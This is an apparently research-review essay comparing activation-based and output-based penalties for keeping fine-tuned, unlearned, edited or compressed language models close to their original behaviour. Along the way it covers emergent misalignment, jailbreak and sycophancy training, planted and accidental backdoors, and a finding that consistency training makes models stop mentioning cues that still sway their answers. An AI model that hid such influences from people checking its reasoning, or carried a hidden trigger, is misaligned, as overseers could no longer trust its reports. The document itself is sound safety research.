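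Derivative matching also misses the silent ReLU neuron, because the neuron's output stays at zero around both anchors and so its derivatives there are zero too. Adding noise would reveal the neuron only by activating it, which with $\sigma = 0.1$ would happen about once in 5,000 draws at each anchor. The harmful case note lies well outside the neighbourhood where matching at the anchors constrains the model. A backdoor planted deliberately can be even harder to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing on sampled inputs will reveal.

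## Experiments that compare activation penalties with output penalties

The most direct test is to fine-tune one model twice on the same data, once with an activation penalty and once with an output penalty, and compare the two versions on prompts about other topics. Kaczér and colleagues did this with data that causes emergent misalignment. The output penalty removed at least 90% of the misaligned answers, while the activation penalty, which was probably too weak to have any effect, removed almost none. Activation matching has done better on other tasks, but it doesn't consistently beat output matching.

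### Four harmful datasets, two penalties

Each of the four datasets contains examples of one narrow kind of harm, either code with hidden security holes or subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples from each, using LoRA. They then asked it 24 open-ended general questions (eight questions in three formats), and GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The researchers also asked the model 30 questions on each dataset's subject to measure how well it had learned the narrow harm.

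Both anchors were computed on the fine-tuning examples, so the general questions test whether they protect against misalignment on unrelated prompts. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with $\lambda = 0.1$ for KL and $\lambda = 1.0$ for LDIFS.

| Training data | General: no penalty | General: KL | General: LDIFS | In-domain: no penalty | In-domain: KL | In-domain: LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
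| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 3.64 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.98 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 26.75 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 22.03 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 20.21 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 51.27 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 24.42 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 17.70 |

The KL penalty also reduced the share of incoherent general answers after legal training, from 22.67% to 2.25%. The model therefore didn't look safer merely because it gave more incoherent answers, which don't count as misaligned. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, for which Kaczér and colleagues report results for KL but not LDIFS, the KL penalty reduced general misalignment from 40.83% to 5.83% after legal training and from 35.42% to 2.50% after medical training.

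Each score comes from a single run. For the KL penalty on the legal data, the paper gives 2.21% in one place and 2.96% in another at the same $\lambda$. That difference is small compared with a fall of more than 20 points.

### Did the activation penalty do anything?

The KL penalty weakened in-domain learning on every dataset, not only the medical one. Kaczér and colleagues also tried five values of $\lambda$ for each penalty, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the medical results, again in percent:

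| $\lambda$ | General: KL | In-domain: KL | General: LDIFS | In-domain: LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 19.75 | 51.73 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 | 21.17 | 52.43 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 | 21.29 | 52.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 | 21.67 | 53.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 | 20.42 | 51.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 20.21 | 51.27 |

At $\lambda = 0.03$, the KL-penalized model gave bad medical advice as often as the model with no penalty, but its general misalignment was about half as high. The same $\lambda$ cut general misalignment by 87% and in-domain misalignment by 3% on the code data, and by 47% and 10% on the security data. The gap was narrower on the legal data, where general misalignment fell by 27% and in-domain misalignment by 14%. Some of the protection therefore can't be explained by the model learning less of the harmful behavior. A KL penalty computed only on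 harmful medical examples changed how the model answered unrelated questions, even though the model still learned to give the harmful advice.

Raising $\lambda$ a hundredfold under LDIFS changed general misalignment and in-domain learning by at most about two points each. On the arithmetic task with swapped symbols, accuracy under LDIFS (29% to 38%) was about the same as without a penalty. The penalty never reduced learning, as it eventually would have if it had really constrained the model.

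The scale of the distance may explain why. As defined in the paper, LDIFS sums squared differences over every compared layer, position and coordinate, which should produce a large number. Irpan and colleagues changed their models' behaviour with a weight of only 0.0001 on an averaged squared distance. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. But if a weight of 1.0 has no visible effect, the LDIFS code may average over coordinates as well, or shrink the distance in some other way.

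The KL penalty may have been heavier than its $\lambda$ suggests. When the anchor prompts are the training examples, both loss terms apply to the same tokens, and they combine into one. If $y$ is the training token at some position, then

$$-\log p_\theta(y)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta_0}\|p_\theta)=-(1+\lambda)\sum_z q(z)\log p_\theta(z)+\text{const},\qquad q(z)=\frac{\mathbf{1}[z=y]+\lambda\,p_{\theta_0}(z)}{1+\lambda}.$$

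The model is in effect learning a blend $q$ of the training answer and the reference model's own prediction. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the blend gives the training token a probability of at least $1/1.1$, or 91%, so a fully trained model should still assign the highest probability to the new answers in the arithmetic task. But the KL-penalized model failed to learn them. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or the code may have summed the divergence over all the tokens in an answer while averaging the task loss. Using the KL divergence in the other direction would also penalize new tokens more heavily when the reference model gives them very low probability.

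The experiment therefore compares a fairly strong output anchor with an activation anchor that was close to inactive. It is good evidence that output anchors can protect behaviour on unrelated prompts, but only weak evidence that activation anchors can't. A better test would raise the LDIFS weight until in-domain learning starts to fall.

Stronger KL penalties also slowed useful learning outside the arithmetic task. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with a weight of 1.0. Mixing selected safe conversations into the fine-tuning data gave them a better overall trade-off than either penalty.

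### Output anchors outside the training domain

A developer can keep the KL penalty from working against the training task by computing it on prompts from other domains, as Soligo, Turner and colleagues did in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). The model can then learn to give bad medical advice as long as its predictions on other subjects stay close to the reference model's.

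Kaczér and colleagues report that the penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that misalignment spreads again after very little training without it. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that a model can become generally misaligned more easily than narrowly misaligned, because general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights and is a more stable solution.

An anchor used once may therefore not protect the medical assistant permanently. If a hospital later fine-tunes the model on its own records without the anchor, the model could move to the broader solution that the penalty had prevented. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep the anchor in place through every later round of training. This result comes from an output anchor. An activation anchor might leave the model more stable if it preserves the original mechanism instead of only suppressing its replacement. Testing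 this would require removing the penalty and training the model further.

### Where LDIFS did work

LDIFS comes from research on images, where it had a clear effect. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues tested it in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, on one of ten datasets at a time, including satellite photographs, traffic signs and house numbers. All the anchor prompts were images from the fine-tuning dataset.

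They measured forgetting with linear probes. For each of the other datasets, they froze the fine-tuned encoder, trained a new linear classifier on its output, and compared the accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the original encoder's output. After ordinary fine-tuning on house numbers, accuracy on the other datasets fell by an average of 8.73 percentage points. L2SP, which penalizes the squared distance between the old and new weights, reduced the drop to 2.11 points, and LDIFS reduced it to 0.29. After fine-tuning on satellite photographs, accuracy changed by −3.75 points with ordinary fine-tuning, −0.85 with L2SP and +1.32 with LDIFS, so the LDIFS encoder did slightly better on the other datasets than the original.

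The models trained with LDIFS also learned the new tasks. On house numbers they reached 96.95%, compared with 97.50% without a penalty and 96.54% with L2SP. On traffic signs they reached 97.81%, compared with 98.53% without a penalty and 95.00% with L2SP. LDIFS had the best average on the other datasets in eight of the ten cases, and L2SP had the best in the other two (photographs of cars and the CIFAR-100 collection of everyday objects). Mukhoti and colleagues also fine-tuned nine encoders from four model families on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and all nine forgot least when trained with LDIFS.

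More important for activation anchors, the match carried over to images the penalty had not covered. After fine-tuning on satellite photographs with LDIFS, the encoder's features stayed close to the original ones on everyday objects and traffic signs. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning images alone can be enough to preserve the original behaviour. The result also shows that their penalty was active, whereas the one on Qwen may not have been.

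But a linear probe measures something weaker than a disposition. It retrains the final step, so it shows whether the encoder still separates the classes, not whether the original model would still act on that difference. The medical assistant could stop refusing harmful requests while keeping a good internal signal for them, and a probe for that signal would show no forgetting. The test also somewhat favours LDIFS, since the probe uses the kind of features the penalty preserves.

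None of the six fine-tuning methods in this comparison penalized changes in the output. Four had no penalty for moving away from the original model, and the other two were versions of L2SP, which penalizes changes in the weights. The CLIP results therefore show that activation matching did better than weight matching on unseen images, but not whether output matching would have done as well.

### Untaught properties in distillation

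A model trained to match only another model's outputs can also pick up its other properties, including on inputs where the two were never matched. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher. One method it tested matched the teacher's output probabilities using KL divergence. Another, called Hint, matched features at a single middle layer by squared distance. A third, contrastive method trained the student's features just before the output to resemble the teacher's on the same image and differ from the teacher's on images of other classes.

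In the clearest case, Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on images with randomly changed colours, so that it gave the same label to an image and its recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. The students trained only on images without these colour changes. A student trained without the teacher gave both images the same label for 71.3% of such pairs, compared with 82.1% for a student trained with KL and 79.5% for one trained with the contrastive method. When the teacher hadn't learned to ignore colour, the students' scores dropped considerably, so the improvement came from this teacher's invariance to colour and not from distillation in general.

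The student barely picked up the teacher's habit under Hint, which matches features at a middle layer. As Ojha and colleagues moved the match to deeper layers, closer to the output scores, agreement between student and teacher kept rising. They suggest that matching a middle layer leaves the rest of the student free to work differently. The match doesn't constrain the weights in later layers, so the student can turn the same intermediate features into different decisions.

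The three methods differed less in how well they passed on the teacher's vulnerability to altered images. Ojha and colleagues made slight changes to images so that they fooled the teacher, a ResNet50, and then showed them to ResNet18 students. The images fooled a student trained without distillation 44.2% of the time and the distilled students, including the Hint student, 48% to 52% of the time. The effect disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a convolutional network, so it depends on how similarly the two networks work.

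In these experiments, matching late in the network, at the output or just before it, passed on a property that nobody tested during training, while matching only the middle did not. This supports a more limited claim than either side of the dispute makes. An activation anchor that compares layers throughout the network avoids Hint's weakness, and the model it trains also has the advantage of starting as a copy of the reference. The students learned from scratch in a different architecture, so there was no reason to expect their later layers to resemble the teacher's.

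### Training a model to ignore a cue

Irpan and colleagues compared activation penalties with output penalties on two problems in which extra text in a prompt changes the model's answer. In sycophancy, the model goes along with a user's wrong opinion. In jailbreaks, the model answers a harmful request because it is wrapped in a role-play or similar text. Each problem gives pairs of prompts, a clean prompt $x$ and a version $x'$ with the extra text added.

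Their activation method, activation consistency training (ACT), pulls the model's activations on $x'$ towards the frozen model's activations on $x$. The output method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), takes a response $y$ that the original model wrote to $x$ and fine-tunes the model to give the same response to $x'$. Averaged over many such responses, its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)+H\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

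The last term is the entropy, or randomness, of the original model's responses, and training can't change it. BCT is therefore an output anchor that pulls the trained model's responses on one prompt toward the original model's responses on another.

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained on questions from three collections and tested on a fourth, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For jailbreaks, they trained on 830 to 1,330 pairs per model in which the model refused a clean request but answered the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. They tested on other harmful requests, using both familiar and new jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion, and the percentage of attacks that succeeded on ClearHarm, one of the two jailbreak tests.

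| Model | Resisted: original | Resisted: ACT | Resisted: BCT | Attacks: original | Attacks: ACT | Attacks: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

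The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, but BCT stopped far more jailbreaks. Averaged over both jailbreak tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 57.5% of the time on the original model, 38.1% after ACT and 5.7% after BCT. BCT also made the model more cautious. The original model answered 93.8% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% after ACT and 75.5% after BCT.

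BCT's lead on jailbreaks could therefore partly reflect a greater readiness to refuse anything suspicious. Gemma 2 2B gives a fairer comparison, because the two versions answered almost the same share of harmless requests. ACT answered 69.8% and BCT 67.4% on one test, and 93.3% and 92.2% on the other. These differences are within the noise, since each test had about a hundred prompts or fewer. ACT still let through 16.9% of ClearHarm attacks, compared with only 2.1% for BCT, so at least on this model, extra caution alone doesn't explain the advantage of output matching.

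Irpan and colleagues found that ACT was at best slightly better than BCT. They had expected activation training either to prove too difficult or to work much better than output training, and they write that this expectation was wrong. Models trained with ACT tended to make fewer unnecessary refusals, and their refusals were more varied. After ACT, Gemini more often explained why it wouldn't help, or played along with a role-play without giving the dangerous information. Training with both losses at once gave almost the same result as BCT alone (6.6% of attacks succeeded), possibly because BCT's gradients outweighed ACT's.

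They also trained Gemma 3 4B on each loss while tracking the other. BCT moved the activations on wrapped and clean prompts further apart, and ACT did little to reduce BCT's loss, yet both improved resistance to sycophancy by 11 or 12 points. A model can therefore acquire the wanted disposition while its activations move away from the target, so the activation match isn't necessary for the behaviour. ACT's small effect on BCT's loss is less surprising, since that loss depends on the exact wording of a response and a model can reach the same answer in other words.

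These results are only indirect evidence about ordinary anchors, which compare two models on the same prompt. An ordinary anchor's penalty starts at zero and increases if the model's activations or outputs change. ACT trains the model to close an existing gap between its activations on two prompts, so it teaches a new disposition, even though the target comes from the model itself. An ordinary anchor on the wrapped prompts would preserve the original model's mistake of answering them. An ordinary anchor also competes with training on a separate new task, which was absent from the ACT and BCT experiments.

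The two losses also cover different token positions. BCT's loss covers the response, while ACT's covers the tokens that both prompts share at the end. When a jailbreak puts its text after the request, that shared ending may be little more than the formatting that closes the user's message. Irpan and colleagues note that this weakens ACT on such jailbreaks. Some of BCT's advantage may therefore come from the positions it covers rather than from its use of outputs.

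### More internal targets and unfamiliar cues

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two internal targets to the comparison. MLPCT matches the values of the neurons inside each MLP after their activation function. AttCT matches attention weights, which determine how much each position draws from the earlier ones. A penalty on the residual stream doesn't cover these values, so matching them could catch some of the changes that cancel out in the residual stream.

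On average across five models, both new methods did much better than BCT on sycophancy. AttCT also had the largest gains on jailbreaks, though ACT's were within AttCT's margin of error. This reverses Irpan and colleagues' ranking for jailbreaks, even though the two papers share two models (Gemma 3 4B and 27B). The training data, adapters and other details may matter as much as whether the penalty is on activations or outputs.

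Output matching did better on other problems. In one test, Gautam and colleagues put biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure in the prompt, which can lead a model to speak as that figure and adopt the figure's views. They trained only on facts about Hitler, then tested on him and 43 other figures. BCT and MLPCT both stopped Gemma 3 27B from adopting these identities, but MLPCT also made its answers worse when the figure was harmless. AttCT only partly stopped the model from adopting the identities, and ACT's effect varied by figure.

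Another test used prefilling, an attack that starts the model's reply with the opening words of a compliant answer. BCT eliminated the effect. The three internal methods had tiny losses, which left them almost nothing to train on, probably because the added words come after the request. A language model processes text from left to right, so later words can't change the activations at earlier positions, and the activations with and without the prefill already match wherever the text is the same. This failure comes from the choice of positions and isn't evidence against matching activations in general.

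When a user repeatedly rejects Gemma's answers, the model can start to produce text that resembles distress. BCT nearly removed this behaviour from Gemma 3 27B. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT all made it more frequent than in the untrained model, and they also reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests. An activation loss can damage a disposition on prompts it doesn't cover, even when it is meant to make the model more stable.

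Sometimes training on one problem helped with the other instead. BCT training on jailbreaks alone also reduced sycophancy, and MLPCT training on sycophancy improved resistance to jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues traced the effects of the three internal methods to one shared linear pathway through the residual stream, while BCT had learned a different direction. This fits Irpan and colleagues' finding that training on one loss hardly reduces the other.

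For conditional misalignment, Gautam and colleagues tested only BCT. They first fine-tuned three models on harmful data, using a system prompt to request the bad behaviour. This method, called inoculation prompting, ties the behaviour to that prompt, so it can return when the prompt is used again. They then trained the models to answer under the harmful system prompt as they did without it. Misalignment fell to nearly zero under that prompt, and below the baselines under paraphrases and indirect versions of it. An output anchor can therefore protect behaviour on cued prompts if the developer knows the cue and includes it in training.

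However, the benefits of output matching don't always extend to cues the model wasn't trained on. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained models with BCT to ignore one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on five other kinds. Llama 3.1 8B also became less likely to follow the other cues. GPT OSS 20B did not improve significantly on average across these cues, mainly because it became more likely to follow one of them, a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

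BCT also made both models less likely to mention a cue when adding it had switched their answer to the one it suggested. The response to the clean prompt never mentions a cue, so copying that response trains the model to leave it out, even when the cue still affects the answer. Someone checking the model's reasoning for bias would then find fewer signs of it. Imran and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to match only how often the model chose the suggested answer, without constraining the rest of the response. On the unfamiliar cues, this method reduced cue-following at least as much as BCT did, without significantly reducing mentions of any of them. Imran and colleagues expect ACT to share BCT's drawback, because it also trains the model to process the prompt as though the cue weren't there, but they compared their method only with BCT.

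## Evidence from unlearning, model editing and compression

Researchers who remove knowledge from a model, change single facts in it or compress it often keep its activations close to the original model's on a sample of ordinary text. They then test the modified model on thousands of questions outside that sample, so their work indirectly tests activation anchors. Matching activations on ordinary text preserves the model's answers on unrelated subjects fairly well, but much less well on questions that resemble what the training changed.

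The comparison with the medical assistant has limits. Fine-tuning on medical answers trains a model to respond in a new way, whereas unlearning scrambles activations, editing replaces single facts and compression only adds rounding errors. Also, most of the tests measure what a model knows rather than what it tends to do, so a good score doesn't show that refusals would have survived.

### Scrambling hazardous knowledge

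Unlearning is training that removes knowledge from a model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted models to lose knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks and to keep everything else. Their method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\|h_{\theta,\ell}(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\,\|h_{\theta,\ell}(x)-h_{\theta_0,\ell}(x)\|^2 .$$

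$F$ is a set of hazardous texts, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ is a number that sets the target vector's length. The first term pulls the activations on hazardous text toward this meaningless vector. The second is an activation anchor at a single layer $\ell$, whose prompts are passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the chat model Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose layer 7 and $\alpha = 1200$, and trained only the MLPs in that layer and the two before it. They froze all later layers, so a perfect match at layer 7 would give identical outputs. RMU therefore avoids the weakness of the Hint method, which let the later layers change.

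The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that two models answered correctly before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B: before | after | Yi-34B: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| Hazardous chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
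| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Matching one layer's activations on Wikipedia text preserved most of what the models knew about most subjects. It also preserved most of their ability to hold a conversation, although Wikipedia articles contain no exchanges between a user and an assistant. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn chats out of 10, fell from 7.33 to 7.10.

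Li and colleagues also tried SCRUB, an older method that keeps the model close to the original on the same Wikipedia text by matching outputs with a KL term. SCRUB removed less of the hazardous biology knowledge (accuracy fell from 63.7% to 43.8%) and did more damage to general knowledge, lowering MMLU to 51.2%. SCRUB's worse results may not come from matching outputs instead of activations, because the two methods also treat the hazardous text differently. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on that text away from the original's instead of scrambling a layer's activations, and earlier work found that it performs poorly when most of the relevant text is missing from the sample.

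The losses are concentrated in subjects close to the removed material. Virology scores fell to chance in both models, and computer security scores fell 20 points in one and 38 in the other. These losses barely show in an average over MMLU's 57 subjects, because if all subjects counted equally, Zephyr's 26.5-point loss in virology would lower the average by less than half a point. Some virology questions may depend on knowledge that Li and colleagues meant to remove, so part of that drop may be intended. That explanation is weaker for the law test, in which they removed international and professional law from Zephyr and tried to keep jurisprudence, but its jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. In the parallel tests, removing economics lowered the econometrics score by 4.4 points, and removing physics lowered the mathematics score by 5.4 points.

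Virology and jurisprudence questions are cued prompts, and the anchor text gives the model little information about how to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers and ordinary programming text that could have helped mark this boundary, but RMU worked better without them. They chose Wikitext as the anchor text because its content is clearly different from the hazardous text, so matching activations on it doesn't restore the removed knowledge.

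They did use the unused collections to check the length of the activation vectors. On Yi-34B, it stayed close to the original model's on general biology and programming text, but grew enormously on hazardous text after about 200 training steps. The match on Wikipedia therefore carried over to technical text outside the sample, at least in vector length. But two vectors of equal length can point in different directions, and the same kind of model got most virology questions wrong, which a check on average length would have missed.

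### One word from the removed material

A single word can trigger the failure. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong answer in each of a set of ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the hazardous biology texts. This change should, if anything, make the questions easier, and the original Zephyr-7B scored slightly higher, 58.4% without the word and 59.8% with it. After RMU, the model's score fell from 56.8% without the word to 47.3% with it.

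Dang and colleagues explain this as an accidental backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. Unlearning does much the same by training the model to produce scrambled activations when its input contains words from the hazardous texts. The anchor doesn't prevent this because its prompts lack the trigger. Wikitext dates from 2016, about four years before the virus was named, so no anchor prompt can have contained "SARS-CoV-2".

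This resembles the sceptics' account of fine-tuning, in which training leaves the old mechanism intact and adds a new one that the anchor prompts never activate. That account also fits another of Dang and colleagues' experiments, in which retraining unlearned models on between 5 and 1,000 of the removed cybersecurity texts also restored their knowledge of hazardous biology. Cybersecurity texts could hardly have restored that knowledge if unlearning had erased it.

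The comparison covers nine unlearning methods, all anchored on Wikitext. RMU and two variants match activations, while the other six match outputs, by KL divergence or by squared differences between log-probabilities. All nine removed hazardous knowledge about equally well, leaving accuracy on it between 26% and 29%, so the comparison roughly meets the requirement to hold the new learning equal.

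| What the anchor matches | MMLU, unchanged | MMLU with the word | Range with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (3 methods, average) | 56.7 | 46.5 | 43.3 to 48.8 |
| Outputs (6 methods, average) | 55.2 | 33.8 | 24.9 to 43.2 |

The activation-matching and output-matching methods differ by 1.5 points on unchanged questions, but by almost 13 points once the word appears. The worst output-matching method did no better than guessing. This is clearer evidence for activation anchors on cued prompts than most of the direct comparisons provide, but it is not a clean test because the forgetting terms differ too. The activation methods scramble one layer, whereas the output methods lower the probability of the hazardous text, and some also teach the model to answer "I don't know". A more aggressive forgetting term can itself make a model more fragile, as happened with RMU when Dang and colleagues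 increased $c$. A better experiment would keep RMU's forgetting term and replace only its activation-matching term with a KL term.

Among the output methods, the distance measure made no consistent difference. Squared log-probability differences did better than KL with one forgetting term (43.2% against 29.4%) and worse with another (24.9% against 40.8%).

Dang and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions and comes closer to measuring a disposition than MMLU does. The original model scored 38.5%. The three activation-matching methods scored between 38.6% and 39.6%, and the output-matching methods between 34.2% and 43.3%. Matching activations on Wikipedia text kept the score more stable than matching outputs, which lowered it in some cases and raised it in others. But the test is multiple choice and contains no trigger words,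 so it doesn't show how truthful the models would be in conversation or on prompts close to the removed material.

Their remedy is to add random noise to the original model's activations before using them as the target. RMU's score on questions with the word rose from 47.3% to 52.3%, and that of one variant rose from 43.3% to 56.6%. The reason is less clear than it looks. For a squared distance at the same layer and noise $\delta$ with an average of zero,

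$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\theta-(h_{\theta_0}+\delta)\|^2=\|h_\theta-h_{\theta_0}\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so on average the noise doesn't change the training gradient. Any benefit for RMU must come from the randomness the noise adds to individual training steps. Noise in a model's inputs works differently, because it constrains the model in a neighbourhood of each anchor.

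### Editing thousands of facts

Model editing changes what a model states about particular facts, such as the capital of a country, without general retraining. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. The vector that enters the matrix is a key, which encodes a subject and a relation ("the latest Olympic Games were held in"), and the vector that leaves it is a value, which encodes the answer ("Paris"). To install new facts with keys $K_1$ and values $V_1$, MEMIT looks for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix $W$ that minimizes

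$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\|^2+\lambda\,\|\Delta K_0\|^2 .$$

The columns of $K_0$ are keys from about 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. The second term is an activation anchor on the output of one matrix, and the problem has an exact solution. Write $C=\lambda K_0K_0^\top$, and take a single new fact with key $k$ whose value has to change by $r$. The edit then changes the matrix's response to any other input $x$ by

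$$\Delta x=r\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}x}{1+k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

The numerator measures how much $x$ resembles the edited key, giving the most weight to directions that are rare in the sample. Suppose $C$ has the value 100 along a common direction and 0.01 along a rare one, and the edited key is $(1,1)$. The new fact receives 99% of its intended change. An input $(1,0)$, which shares only the common direction, receives 0.01% of that change, while an input $(0,1)$, which shares only the rare direction, receives 99%. The edit therefore also affects other inputs that share the rare direction, even though the sampled facts show almost no change.

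*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this penalty with the kind of null-space projection that Peng and colleagues use. It computes the projection once, with a cutoff of 0.01 for the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$. An exact null space would leave the sampled facts untouched. Another term protects facts introduced by earlier edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues made 2,000 edits from CounterFact and 2,000 from ZsRE to LLaMA3-8B, and measured how often the model gave the desired answer.

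| Test | Before editing | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts (CounterFact) | 7.9 | 65.7 | 98.9 |
| Edited facts, reworded (CounterFact) | 10.6 | 64.7 | 94.2 |
| Similar facts that nobody edited (CounterFact) | 89.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| Unrelated facts (ZsRE) | 31.9 | 18.5 | 32.6 |

AlphaEdit left unrelated facts intact, but scores on facts similar to the edited ones fell by more than 21 points. RMU showed the same pattern in a much smaller sample. MEMIT damaged both kinds of fact and made the model's text much less fluent.

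That guarantee doesn't hold in practice. The sampled keys usually span the whole input space, so AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate and every edit disturbs the sampled facts slightly (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026, *BetaEdit*). On LLaMA3-8B, Liu and colleagues measured this disturbance as the total change in the matrix's outputs on the sampled keys, and found that it grew throughout 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. The BetaEdit method restores MEMIT's penalty inside the projection and recomputes the projection about every thousand edits. It remained effective after 10,000 edits, by which point existing editors had typically ruined the model's general abilities and could barely install new facts.

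The same accumulation could affect the medical assistant. If the company fine-tunes it every month using the previous month's version as the reference model, each round can pass its check while the total drift grows. If the company instead used the first aligned version as the reference in every round, the penalty would apply to all the drift since that version.

A finding by Liu and colleagues complicates the case for matching on a sample. Editors that also penalize changes to the keys of earlier edits preserve general abilities better, as measured by MMLU, even though this extra penalty involves only the edited facts. Liu and colleagues prove that the extra penalty makes the total change to the weights smaller, as long as successive edits don't cancel one another. In their experiments, general abilities collapsed when that total became large. They also tried three cruder ways to limit the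 total: doubling the ordinary penalty, protecting random keys instead of the edited ones, and dropping the smallest entries of each update. Each helped somewhat but made the edits less successful.

The small size of the weight change may partly explain why editing preserves unsampled behaviour, and matching activations on the sample may contribute less than the designers of these methods assumed. In the image experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, however, matching features prevented more forgetting than penalizing weight changes directly. Thousands of separate edits to a few matrices may be a harder case than one round of fine-tuning. *FisherEdit* (2026) addresses a related question, using ablations to separate the effect of AlphaEdit's projection from that of its cutoff and its ordinary penalty on update size.

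### Rounding and removing weights

Compression reduces the memory and computation a model needs. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets many weights to zero. Layer-by-layer methods often run a few hundred passages, called calibration texts, through the model and choose the compressed matrix $\hat W$ that minimizes $\|\hat W H-WH\|^2$, where $W$ is the layer's original weight matrix and the columns of $H$ are its inputs on those passages. This objective is an activation anchor without a task loss, so nothing trains the model towards new behaviour. Any errors on other prompts therefore come from rounding and from gaps in the sample.

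Fitting a compressed model to sample texts can increase its error on other inputs. Suppose an output adds two features with weights $(0.4, 0.4)$, and the compressed weights must be 0 or 1. Simple rounding gives $(0, 0)$. If the two features always occur together in the calibration texts, every input there is $(1,1)$ and the correct output is 0.8. The best compressed weights are then $(1,0)$, which give 1 and reduce the error from 0.8 to 0.2. But on a prompt that has only the first feature, the correct output is 0.4, so these weights give an error of 0.6, compared with 0.4 under simple rounding. In the same way, calibrating a model on encyclopedia text could distort a feature that matters for refusal if harmful requests combine features differently from that text.

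Research on unlearning gives one reason to worry about behaviour added late in training. Dang and colleagues list quantization among the ways supposedly removed knowledge comes back, probably because unlearning changes the weights only slightly and rounding can undo small changes. Refusal training might be vulnerable for the same reason, and *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that even generic disturbances such as quantization may degrade safety behaviour. This evidence bears only partly on anchors, because the simplest quantization methods round each weight separately and don't match activations.

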